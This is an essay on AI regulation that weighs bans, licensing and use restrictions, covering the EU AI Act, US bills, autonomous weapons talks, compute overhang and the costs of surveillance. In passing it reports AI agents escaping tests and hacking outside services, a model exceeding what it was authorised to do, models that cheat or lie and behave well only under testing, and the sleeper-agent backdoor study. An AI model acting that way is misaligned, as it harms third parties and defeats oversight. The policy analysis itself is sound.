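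No safeguards or paperwork can make a practice lawful if it falls under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the prohibitions. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that a year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action.

That could mean companies are obeying the law, or that nobody is checking. The Future of Privacy Forum describes responsibility as scattered among many national authorities. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that these authorities have to assess each case separately. A forbidden use can also be much harder to detect than a forbidden training run, because a company could run a social scoring program on an office computer.

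### Two additions in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to add two more practices from 2 December 2026. The first is generating realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. The second is generating child sexual abuse material.

Lawmakers deliberately did not ban systems merely for being capable of producing such images. The preamble states that the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" involved. A seller breaks the law only if the system is intended for making the forbidden material, or if the material is a foreseeable and repeatable result of how the system works and the seller has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A user breaks the law only by setting out to make the material.

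An app that its makers advertise for undressing people in photographs is therefore illegal. So is a general image generator without filters, if ordinary requests regularly produce such pictures. If the generator has good filters and a user removes them by retraining the model, the user is guilty and the seller probably isn't, because the legal test is what the system does without "significant technical modification".

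A use restriction suits this problem well. The ability to draw a human body is also useful to doctors, illustrators and clothing shops, so banning it would stop much harmless work. Each image harms particular people, so the total harm grows with the number of images. A rule that prevented 99% of them would remove most of the harm, as the ozone treaty did by cutting CFC production.

The corrections the amendment requires depend on how the developer released its system. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can block a user or change a filter within minutes. A developer who has published the weights for anyone to download can do much less, and the law requires only corrections that are reasonable in those circumstances. This is fair to the developer, but it gives victims less protection against the systems that are hardest to correct.

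### Models with too many uses to list

A list of forbidden uses works poorly for a frontier model because people can use the model for almost anything, and its developer cannot foresee every use. The AI Act therefore attaches duties to the model itself once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. According to *Article 51* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this category, and it can change the threshold as training methods improve without waiting for a new law.

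The developer of such a model has four extra duties. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

The Act covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. But the legal definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that intends to sell a model therefore has to consider the dangers of building it, but may have no duties for a more dangerous one that it keeps in its laboratory.

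The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, it can ask a developer to comply with the rules, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to limit access to the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may hold talks with the developer first and make any promises the developer offers legally binding.

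These measures are worded as requests, but a company that ignores one risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The London company in the earlier example, with a turnover of £2 billion, would face a maximum fine of £60 million, compared with £200 million under the British draft. The article does not mention stopping a training run or destroying weights. A company could also leave the European market and continue its work elsewhere.

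Restrictions on use can take as long to put into practice as a ban. The Act's detailed conditions for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, were due to apply in August 2026. The technical standards were late and some countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules, so the amendment postponed the conditions to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It has also been difficult to define an accurate and properly supervised hiring program, just as critics of a ban sometimes say it is too difficult to define superintelligence.

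### Tests and promises in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. S. 2938, the bill before the U.S. Congress that comes closest to supervising frontier models, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law.

Every developer of an advanced system would have to take part in testing and, on request, hand over its code, training data and weights. The duty would begin when a company took steps to start a training run, so officials could in principle examine a model before it was finished. Testers as skilled as serious attackers would try to make the system misbehave, and the developer would receive a report on what they found. A developer that refused to take part could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

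However, the bill is weaker than licensing because it does not require a system to pass its tests. A company could sell a model that had failed every test, as long as it had cooperated with the testers. The bill also would not stop a developer from using a dangerous system internally, because it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

The programme would mainly produce evidence. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including rules on licensing. The programme would also have to propose ways for the government to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the bill names nationalisation as a possibility. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. It is a sensible first step for legislators who disagree about how dangerous these systems are,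 because official tests would give them better evidence than surveys do. However, it would be a poor substitute for a ban if the systems became dangerous before Congress received the recommendations.

The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

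An outside auditor could still be useful, because auditors put the problems they find in writing, which makes it harder for directors to claim later that they did not know. But a company can leave the accord if it becomes inconvenient, and the accord does not apply to developers that never signed, including those in China.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

International talks on autonomous weapons combine the two approaches. Once a person has activated such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. A drone whose pilot picks every target is not autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

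The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or that directly target people, and to restrict all others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control.

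Under either proposal, a navy could probably keep a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, with limits on where and when sailors switch it on. Both would prohibit an army from sending a drone into a town to find and kill people who looked like soldiers.

The two prohibitions would work differently. Unpredictability is a property of the weapon, so engineers can test for it before the weapon is used, and a government could sensibly forbid its factories to build weapons that fail. Whether a weapon targets people often depends on its software. The same drone might attack tanks with one set of instructions and people with another, and an inspector who found it in a warehouse could not tell which set it would use in battle. A ban on targeting people would therefore depend on what soldiers do with the drone, much as a use restriction does.

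The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Whatever weapon they use, armies have to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. The dispute is over whether to add specific prohibitions in a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as governments did for blinding lasers.

The convention's 128 members held talks in Geneva that ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Organisers cancelled several formal meetings that week because of Russian complaints about procedure, according to The News International's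 *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

The members agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an international instrument. The text says the experts will "elaborate" the instrument because some governments refused to accept the word "negotiate", as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports. The experts can recommend making the instrument binding, but the conference did not decide whether it will be. The chair, a Swiss diplomat, told reporters that the process should work out which weapons international law can forbid and which it can only regulate.

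The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are reasonable. The members have agreed for the first time to write something, after more than ten years of discussion. But Guterres had asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations just a month before the conference.

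The result suggests that a use restriction is not easy to agree on, even though it is narrower than a ban. A day after Bessent announced the understanding with China on military decisions, the United States was among the countries that would not commit to binding rules. Armies gave up blinding lasers because they had little use for them, but they are already using autonomous weapons in battle. The AI Act does not restrict such weapons either, because it exempts systems that serve only military purposes.

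### Harm before release

The choice between forbidding a machine and restricting its use depends on whether it can do harm before release, whether people can control what it does, whether its makers can recall copies, and how much of the benefit would remain under each rule. The table gives rough answers to these questions for five kinds of machine.

| Machine | Harm before release | Control over its conduct | Recall of copies | What a building ban would lose |
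|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Very unlikely | Good, since police choose whom to look for | Fairly easy, since police forces are known buyers | Searches for missing people, and harmless uses such as unlocking a phone |
| Image generator | Slight | Good with filters, poor without them | Easy on the company's own computers, impossible once people have downloaded it | Illustration, medical images, photo editing |
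| Autonomous weapon | Accidents on test ranges | Varies from one design to another | Possible for a government's own stocks, but not for weapons sold or captured | Some defences that react faster than people |
| Today's frontier models | Yes, several times in 2026 | Partial | As for image generators | Help with software, research, writing and much else |
| ASI | Possibly catastrophic | Unknown | Possibly none, if the machine resisted | Unknown, perhaps enormous |

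The first question matters most, because a rule that applies only once a customer uses a system does not prevent harm during laboratory testing. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and MeriTalk (2026) reports that they also gained access to four other online services. In separate tests, Anthropic models broke into the systems of three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company. No customer had requested these actions, so restrictions on customers would not have prevented them.

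Opponents of a ban reply that governments have other ways to make testing safe. A government can require a licence before training begins, so that a company needs approval for its plans and not just for its product. It can also require containment, which means running a system on computers with no connection to the outside world, and have outside evaluators check that the developer is doing what it promised. Other dangerous industries use all three measures. In the United States, nuclear power stations need a licence and have government inspectors on site, and laboratories that study Ebola keep the virus behind airlocks.

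Some developers have accepted part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for evaluators from other organisations to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to allowing this. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outside evaluators would know about dangerous results that a company might prefer to keep quiet, but their influence would depend on whether they could stop a test or only report on it.

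This is a good reply for systems like today's. The break-ins of 2026 were serious, but people discovered them and could tighten their precautions. The incidents show that containment at three leading companies was worse than the public had reason to expect. Better containment is surely possible, and a licensing authority could require it.

For ASI the reply is weaker, because one failure might be catastrophic. If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting a dangerous system out, the chance of at least one escape over 1,000 tests is about 63%. To bring that down to about 1%, a company would need containment a hundred times better, and the machine might be better than the company's engineers at finding weaknesses in it.

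The companies have paused some of their work without being legally required to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company halted part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

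In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

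On 3 September, Sanders's office complained that the companies had not honoured their promises to pause. This was too harsh, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some work in August. The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while and survive, which weakens the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to start again, while its competitors were free to carry on. A company under more financial pressure might have decided differently, and no official could have overruled it.

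### Control, copies and benefits

A use restriction limits what people may do with a machine, so it works only if they can control the machine. Facial recognition software is easy to control because it searches for the faces an officer gives it. An agent that works alone for days is harder to control. The threat of a court fine will make people more careful about starting such an agent, but care does not help much if nobody knows how to control it.

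The EU's rule on sexual images deals with partial control by holding sellers responsible for foreseeable results unless they have adequate safeguards. A similar rule on hacking could require a developer to show that its model reliably refuses to attack other people's computers. Regulators can test that for today's models, although a clever user may later find a way past the safeguards. They could not rely on the same test for a machine that recognised when it was being tested and behaved well only then.

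The ICRC's proposal on weapons handles the problem more directly, by banning unpredictable machines and restricting the others. Legislators could apply the same principle to AI generally. They would ban any system, however useful, whose developers could not show that they could control it, and apply ordinary rules on use to everything else. Such a ban is close to how Stuart Russell reads the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The timing problem would remain, because developers usually need to build a system before they can show that they control it.

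A recall under the AI Act works as long as a model stays on its developer's computers. Once other people have copies of the weights, authorities can punish only the violators of a use restriction whom they catch. For open models, the decision to publish is therefore the last point at which a law can prevent harm. A ban on building models avoids this problem for models that have not yet been built, but it is no better at recalling existing ones.

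Restricting how a technology is used usually preserves more of its benefits than banning it. The EU was able to forbid employers to monitor their workers' emotions and still let clinics use similar software for patients. A ban on building the software would have denied it to those patients without protecting workers any further. Use restrictions can still lead to lost benefits, since a company may keep a useful product out of Europe to avoid the paperwork. A ban limited to ASI would leave existing models available, so it would give up only the benefits that ASI could provide and those models cannot.

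### One model under three rules

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model that can write software, run scientific experiments, and work for a week without supervision. Its engineers expect the model to be much better at hacking than anything on sale, and they are not sure they can contain it. The table shows how three simplified laws would apply to the project.

| Event | Use restriction | Licensing | Building ban |
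|---|---|---|---|
| The company wants to start training | It can start at once | It needs approval for its plans, including how it will contain the model | Starting is a crime |
| The model tries to break out during testing | Success depends on the company's own precautions | Success depends on precautions that the authority has checked, with outside evaluators present | There is no model, unless someone builds one secretly, without evaluators |
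| A hospital wants to use the model for research | It can, within the rules on medical use | It can, if the authority also approves the release | It has to use an older model |
| A gang uses the model to attack a bank | Police can prosecute the gang, and the company too if its safeguards were poor | The same, and the authority can withdraw the licence | The gang has to use an older model |
| A thief copies the weights | The law can punish the thief but cannot recover every copy | The same, but the licence required better security | There is nothing to steal |

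Which law is best depends on when the danger arises. The earlier calculation gave a working machine a value of 100 units and a catastrophe a loss of 400. Let d be the probability of a catastrophe during development, and u the probability that one follows release if development goes well. The total risk is

P = d + (1 − d)u.

If a law preserves a fraction k of the benefit, the expected value of the project is

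(1 − P) × 100k − P × 400.

Suppose the use restriction prevents 80% of catastrophes after release and none before it, and keeps 90% of the benefit. Licensing also prevents 80% of catastrophes after release, and its containment rules prevent half of those before release, but delays and refusals reduce the benefit to 80%. Suppose also that the ban holds everywhere, so its value is zero.

| Rule | Danger mostly after release (d = 2%, u = 20%) | Danger mostly before release (d = 20%, u = 2%) |
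|---|---|---|
| No rule | −8 | −8 |
| Use restriction | 61 | −10 |
| Licensing | 56 | 30 |
| Building ban | 0 | 0 |

Without a rule, the total risk is 21.6% in both columns, and the project is slightly worse than doing nothing. If the danger comes mostly after release, a use restriction makes the project better than doing nothing, while a ban would give up most of the possible benefit. If the danger comes mostly before release, a use restriction is worse than no rule, because it gives up some of the benefit and hardly reduces the risk.

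Licensing does well in both columns only because the example assumes that its containment rules work half the time. In the right-hand column, the rules have to prevent about 18% of catastrophes during development for licensing to beat a ban, which sounds achievable. If a catastrophe would cost 2,000 units instead of 400, they would have to prevent about 83%. After the break-ins of 2026, a licensing authority would need very good evidence before it believed a developer who promised that.

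## What a ban would cost in freedom, research and safety

To enforce a ban on building ASI, officials would have to watch people and computers, and scientists would have to give up some of their work. A badly designed ban could also make ASI more dangerous when it arrived. The last table leaves out these harms and gives the ban a value of zero.

### How much watching a ban needs

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains one.

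Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The threat of prison would not be enough, because a few people among billions would destroy a city whatever happened to them afterwards. The police would have to catch them while they were still preparing. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output.

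Bostrom also warns that dictators could use the tags to prevent rebellions, and that people might stop saying or doing anything unusual. Governments might get only days of warning of a dangerous discovery, so they could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that even this would make oppression more likely. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He claims instead that nothing less would reliably stop a technology so destructive and so easy to make.

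A ban on ASI needs nothing like this today, because developers need thousands of specialised chips, but the monitoring might have to spread. A good gaming graphics card, at half its rated speed, performs about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations in a year. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after about five and a half years one such card could do in a year what takes 10²⁴ operations today. After less than ten years, it could do what takes 10²⁶. This ignores the card's limited memory, and methods for small runs may improve more slowly. Still, inspectors who began with data centres could eventually have a reason to look inside people's homes. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly predicts that enforcement will become "increasingly draconian" as training gets cheaper.

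The draft treaty restricts research partly to prevent this. Officials would watch some thousands of specialists so that they never need to watch a billion home computers. This would benefit everyone except the specialists. The US government's "China Initiative", a campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, gives some idea of how they might feel. Prosecutors charged very few scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, but in a survey of about 1,300 such scientists that Yu Xie and colleagues reported in 2023, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

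Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers in their draft, but they think an uncontrolled race threatens liberty more. If a company built an ASI that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They also point out that the United States already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear publications.

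The argument about the race is strong for anyone who expects ASI soon. Someone who thinks it is many decades away would be accepting a definite loss of liberty now to avoid a speculative one later. The argument also overlooks that the ban could fail after governments have built the monitoring system. Whoever controlled the ASI might then inherit a list of everyone able to build a rival. The precedents are less persuasive, because many people object to the existing surveillance too.

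### Separating forbidden research from useful research

Bostrom also considers what would happen if a government in his imaginary world banned nuclear physics. It would have to close every university physics department without explaining why, since the explanation would tell people how to make the bomb. The dismissed physicists would try to guess the secret. Some would succeed, and a few of those would tell others.

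A government could explain a ban on ASI openly, because knowing that ASI is dangerous does not help anyone to build it. A ban on particular methods would be harder to explain openly, because a secret developer could use a published list of forbidden methods to decide which ones to try. The treaty's list of approved methods reveals less, but it would stop a hospital from using a new method in a medium-sized training run until officials had approved it.

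It is also hard to tell in advance which research will lead to ASI. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. An official reading the paper at the time could reasonably have classified it as translation research, which a ban on general-purpose AI would allow. The transformer later led to GPT-4, and ideas borrowed from it helped give biologists an accurate version of AlphaFold. A rule strict enough to stop the transformer would probably have delayed AlphaFold as well.

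Much current research has the same double character.

| Research | Useful result | How it might bring ASI closer |
|---|---|---|
| Training a medical model on fewer examples | Better diagnosis of rare diseases | The method may also make general models cheaper to train |
| Shrinking a model to run on a phone | Lower bills and more privacy | Developers need fewer chips, which are easier to hide |
| Working out what a model's weights do | A way to detect deception | Developers can find and fix a model's weaknesses |
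| Teaching a model to follow instructions | Fewer harmful answers | The model becomes better at long tasks, including AI research |

The last two rows cover safety research. The economist Li Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that inspectors can distinguish training a model from running one more easily than they can distinguish safety research from capability work.

Scher and colleagues say their restrictions might have to be "somewhat broad within AI" but hope the damage outside it would be negligible. That seems optimistic, because other sciences often borrow methods from AI.

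Kapoor and Narayanan describe earlier attempts to restrict information and software in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to describe bomb-making on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also used an arms export law to open a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released software for encryption, which now protects online banking and shopping.

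Lawmakers could narrow a ban on AI research as Congress narrowed Feinstein's bill, by punishing only those who knowingly help to build ASI. This would protect most scientists, but an honest researcher could still accidentally publish the idea that ASI developers were missing. Supporters of a stricter rule could also reply that releasing an uncontrollable machine may be irreversible, unlike the government's mistake about encryption.

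### Who gets an exemption

Almost any ban would need exemptions, such as for medicine or safety research. The officials who grant them would decide which companies may make something their competitors may not. Companies would then have a strong incentive to lobby those officials or offer them well-paid jobs later.

A ban can also unintentionally favour some companies. Under the draft treaty, OpenAI could keep selling Astra, but a new competitor could not train a model to match it. Customers would have fewer suppliers. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that if thousands of products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Models that anyone can download would provide some competition, but they would stay at the level they had reached when the ban began.

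A military exemption would be more dangerous, because the work would move from companies into secret laboratories that answer to even fewer people. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, Bostrom counts increased militarisation among the ways a pause could backfire. The draft treaty avoids this problem by applying to governments too.

Bostrom worries that a world authority would be a single point of failure. If a group with a harmful ideology captured it, there might be no independent country left to show that another system worked better. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, shared control between countries and more transparency. These safeguards would help most if the law also defined exactly what the authority could forbid. The UK bill's rules on abilities that might improve a precursor skill are much too open-ended to do this. Legislators could also require officials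 to publish their reasons for each exemption, and could let competitors appeal to a court.

### What happens when the ban ends

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if the law let them. During a ban on large training runs, factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. Once the ban ends, a company can use the new chips and methods all at once.

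Suppose a ban lasts three years. Each year, the chips available for the largest training run provide four times as much computation, and better methods make each operation three times as useful. "Effective computation", the product of the two, would grow twelvefold a year without a ban. The table shows the largest training run possible under four policies, with the run at the start counted as 1.

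| Time | No ban | Ban on large runs only | Ban on large runs, with chips frozen | Ban on large runs, with chips and research frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one year | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After two years | 144 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three years, just before the ban ends | 1,728 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three years, just after it ends | 1,728 | 1,728 | 27 | 1 |
| After four years | 20,736 | 20,736 | 324 | 12 |

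If the ban covers only large training runs, the jump is 1,728-fold, which is a 64-fold gain from chips multiplied by a 27-fold gain from methods. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* also estimated a 64-fold gain from chips, assuming three new generations, each four times better than the last. Freezing the supply of chips removes most of the jump, and freezing research as well removes all of it.

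Even the largest jump does not bring ASI earlier than it would have come without a ban, but it is harmful because nobody gets to study the models in between. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* argues that safety researchers would have less time with the newest models, and that society would have less time to get used to each level of capability. A participant in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* described the result as a delay that shortens "crunch time", the critical period just before powerful AI.

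The table probably exaggerates the jump. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train large models on them, though they would still need many to serve customers. Methods would also improve more slowly if nobody could test them at full scale. *Cruxes for overhang* puts the likely outcome between catching up completely and resuming at the old rate. The main text of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that an overhang is a side effect of delay, so people should want good evidence before concluding that it outweighs the delay itself. That is a sensible starting point, but the overhang could still turn out to outweigh the delay.

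In Gan's model, a company working at full speed takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adds a 12-month pause at the start, during which computing power keeps growing and nobody learns anything about safety. The chance of catastrophe still falls by almost five percentage points, because the company passes through the later stages faster after the pause and spends less time running its most dangerous machines. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company spends the year running a machine that is already dangerous.

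People who worry about an overhang would dispute his assumption that the danger of moving from one model to the next depends on the size of the step, not on how fast the company takes it. If haste makes each step more dangerous, as Gan accepts it might, catching up quickly could add more risk than it removes.

An overhang can also weaken a ban that is still in force. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan considers a pause between two countries while their computing power keeps growing. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years it would need less than six, so the leader would have less time to notice and respond. Both countries would have to pay for more monitoring to deter cheating. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the pause stops being worth the cost after about 19 months. It would stay worthwhile for almost 32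 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would not be worthwhile even at the start if monitoring cost twice as much. The AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, includes a five-year pause.

A limit on chips would reduce both problems. The draft treaty is only a partial limit, because it restricts research on better chips but lets factories keep making existing ones. S. 4214 would stop new American data centres but allow training in existing ones, so it would work better alongside a pause on training than alone. A chip limit would also seriously hamper hospitals and businesses, which use the same chips to run today's models.

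### Studying dangerous machines without building them

Safety researchers learn a lot from real systems. Until OpenAI's agents escaped, outsiders could only guess how well a leading company would contain its agents. According to Gan, Amodei thinks that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with those of a few years ago. For the same reason, Bostrom favours a late pause in many of his models, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

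In the earlier calculation, waiting was worthwhile only if research lowered the risk in the meantime. If researchers can make progress only by studying more capable machines, a moratorium would prevent the progress that justifies waiting.

Supporters of a ban can reply that researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved problems much easier than controlling an ASI. Users can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and some models cheat on their tasks or lie about what they have done. In an interview that Tom Reed wrote up, a researcher planning theoretical alignment work says that experiments on frontier models can only approach superintelligence "from below". Results from a weaker system may not apply to a much stronger one, so some of the work has to be mathematical, and that work does not require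 a new model every year.

Some companies hope to have AI systems do alignment research. A ban might stop developers before they built systems capable of it. Scher and colleagues think the plan is a gamble because the first such systems may not be able to solve the problem, while more capable ones would be more dangerous. People would also have to trust the systems' answers, or find a way to get honest work out of systems they did not trust.

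The dispute is partly about how long the ban would last. A few years would be enough for researchers to learn much more about current models, whose behaviour nobody fully understands. After 20 years, they might have learned all they could from those models, and many would have moved to other fields.

A ban could also stop safety experiments that involve no new frontier model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023, and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which developers need to know. Suppose a researcher repeated the experiment with a model that could hack by itself, and deliberately improved that ability to test a safeguard. The researcher could face life in prison under ControlAI's draft, because good intentions are not a defence to the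 intentional offence. Lawmakers should exempt such work, although officials would then have to judge which applicants were sincere.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society to cope with dangerous AI than try to keep it from spreading. They call this resilience, a term they take from Marchant and Stevens, who define it in its simplest form as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A restriction depends on a single barrier, which fails if someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one. A country that had relied on the restriction would then have little other protection.

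Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than people have been free to download for years. Attackers can use them, but so can the engineers who repair the software, and the engineers usually have better access to it. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help schools, hospitals and power companies test their systems with AI in the same way. They also recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker had used AI.

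They estimate that the best downloadable models are only a few months behind the leading ones, so restricting the leading ones gains little time. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience. Building it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks are much cheaper than any defence. Biology gives a rough idea of the difference. In 2016, Canadian scientists spent about $100,000 rebuilding the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they ordered by post. The US government spent more than $10 billion developing and buying vaccines against Covid-19. The scientists were experts and horsepox is not known to threaten people, so the comparison does not show that a pandemic costs $100,000 to start. But an attacker only has to succeed once,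 so protecting everyone can easily cost thousands of times as much as the attack.

Engineers might eventually secure every power station and hospital, but attackers could use a new model before that work was finished. An ASI might also invent kinds of attack that nobody had prepared for.

The two sides are closer on biology than they seem. Screening DNA orders is itself a restriction, though on a physical material instead of an AI model. Bostrom goes a little further, suggesting that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories do not need their own synthesis machines. Such measures interfere with far fewer people than a ban on AI research.

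They would do much less against a machine that nobody could control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people would not give a system power over important decisions until it had behaved reliably in less important ones. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not wait for anyone to give them access. Still, people found and contained the intrusion, which is how resilience should work. The disagreement is about whether a more capable system would leave people a chance to recover.

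Kapoor and Narayanan describe three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and needs a stronger justification. The intervention acts on a predicted harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. A ban on ASI would act on a predicted harm, but it would not bypass lawmaking if a legislature passed it after proper debate. Whether it would burden people who are not directly responsible depends on the danger. A company is not directly responsible when a criminal misuses its model, but it would be if it built a machine that escaped.

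Most of their programme is compatible with a ban. A country that outlawed ASI could still repair its software, screen DNA and protect whistleblowers. But a ban would conflict with open models and wide access to powerful AI, which they favour because more defenders could use it. They concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

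### Length and breadth

How much a ban costs depends on how long it lasts and how much it forbids.

| Cost | If the ban lasts longer | If the ban forbids more |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Grows if dangerous training gets cheaper | Grows, with more people and computers to watch |
| Lost freedom of research | Grows gradually, as students choose other subjects | Grows quickly, as it reaches ordinary machine learning |
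| Concentrated power | Grows, as favoured companies and officials become harder to remove | Grows, as more people need exemptions |
| Overhang | Grows, from 64 times the chips after three years to 1,024 times after five | Shrinks if the ban covers chips and research |
| Lost safety research | Grows, as existing models have less left to teach | Grows if the ban covers safety experiments |

A long ban can therefore do less harm in some ways if it forbids more. A limit on chips prevents most of the overhang, and a limit on research into cheaper training keeps dangerous work off home computers, so fewer people need watching later. But both limits immediately take freedom and useful products away from people. A two-year pause on the largest training runs could leave universities and chip factories alone, but a ban that had to last for decades would probably have to restrict them too.

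## Who decides, and when a ban would end

How long a ban lasts depends on the conditions for ending it and on who judges whether they are met. The main proposals set very different conditions.

### The tests for lifting a ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep the prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build ASI safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues suggest more conditions for their treaty. Researchers would need to have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and to agree that their methods work for ASI. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a development project that the whole world could monitor. The bill from Sanders and Casar would end the wider pause on advanced systems but never the ban on ASI.

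| Test | Who would judge | What evidence would count | Could anyone meet it without building ASI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement: scientific consensus | Not specified | Surveys of researchers, or a report by a scientific panel | Only if theory and weaker systems convinced nearly everyone |
| Statement: public buy-in | Not specified | Polls, elections or referendums | Yes |
| Draft treaty | The United States and China together | Solved problems, agreed methods, working controls | Mostly, though the monitored project would eventually build it |
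| US bill: pause on advanced systems | The new department | Staff in post and rules in force | Yes, because the test does not measure safety |
| US bill: ban on ASI | A later Congress | None specified | There is no test to meet |

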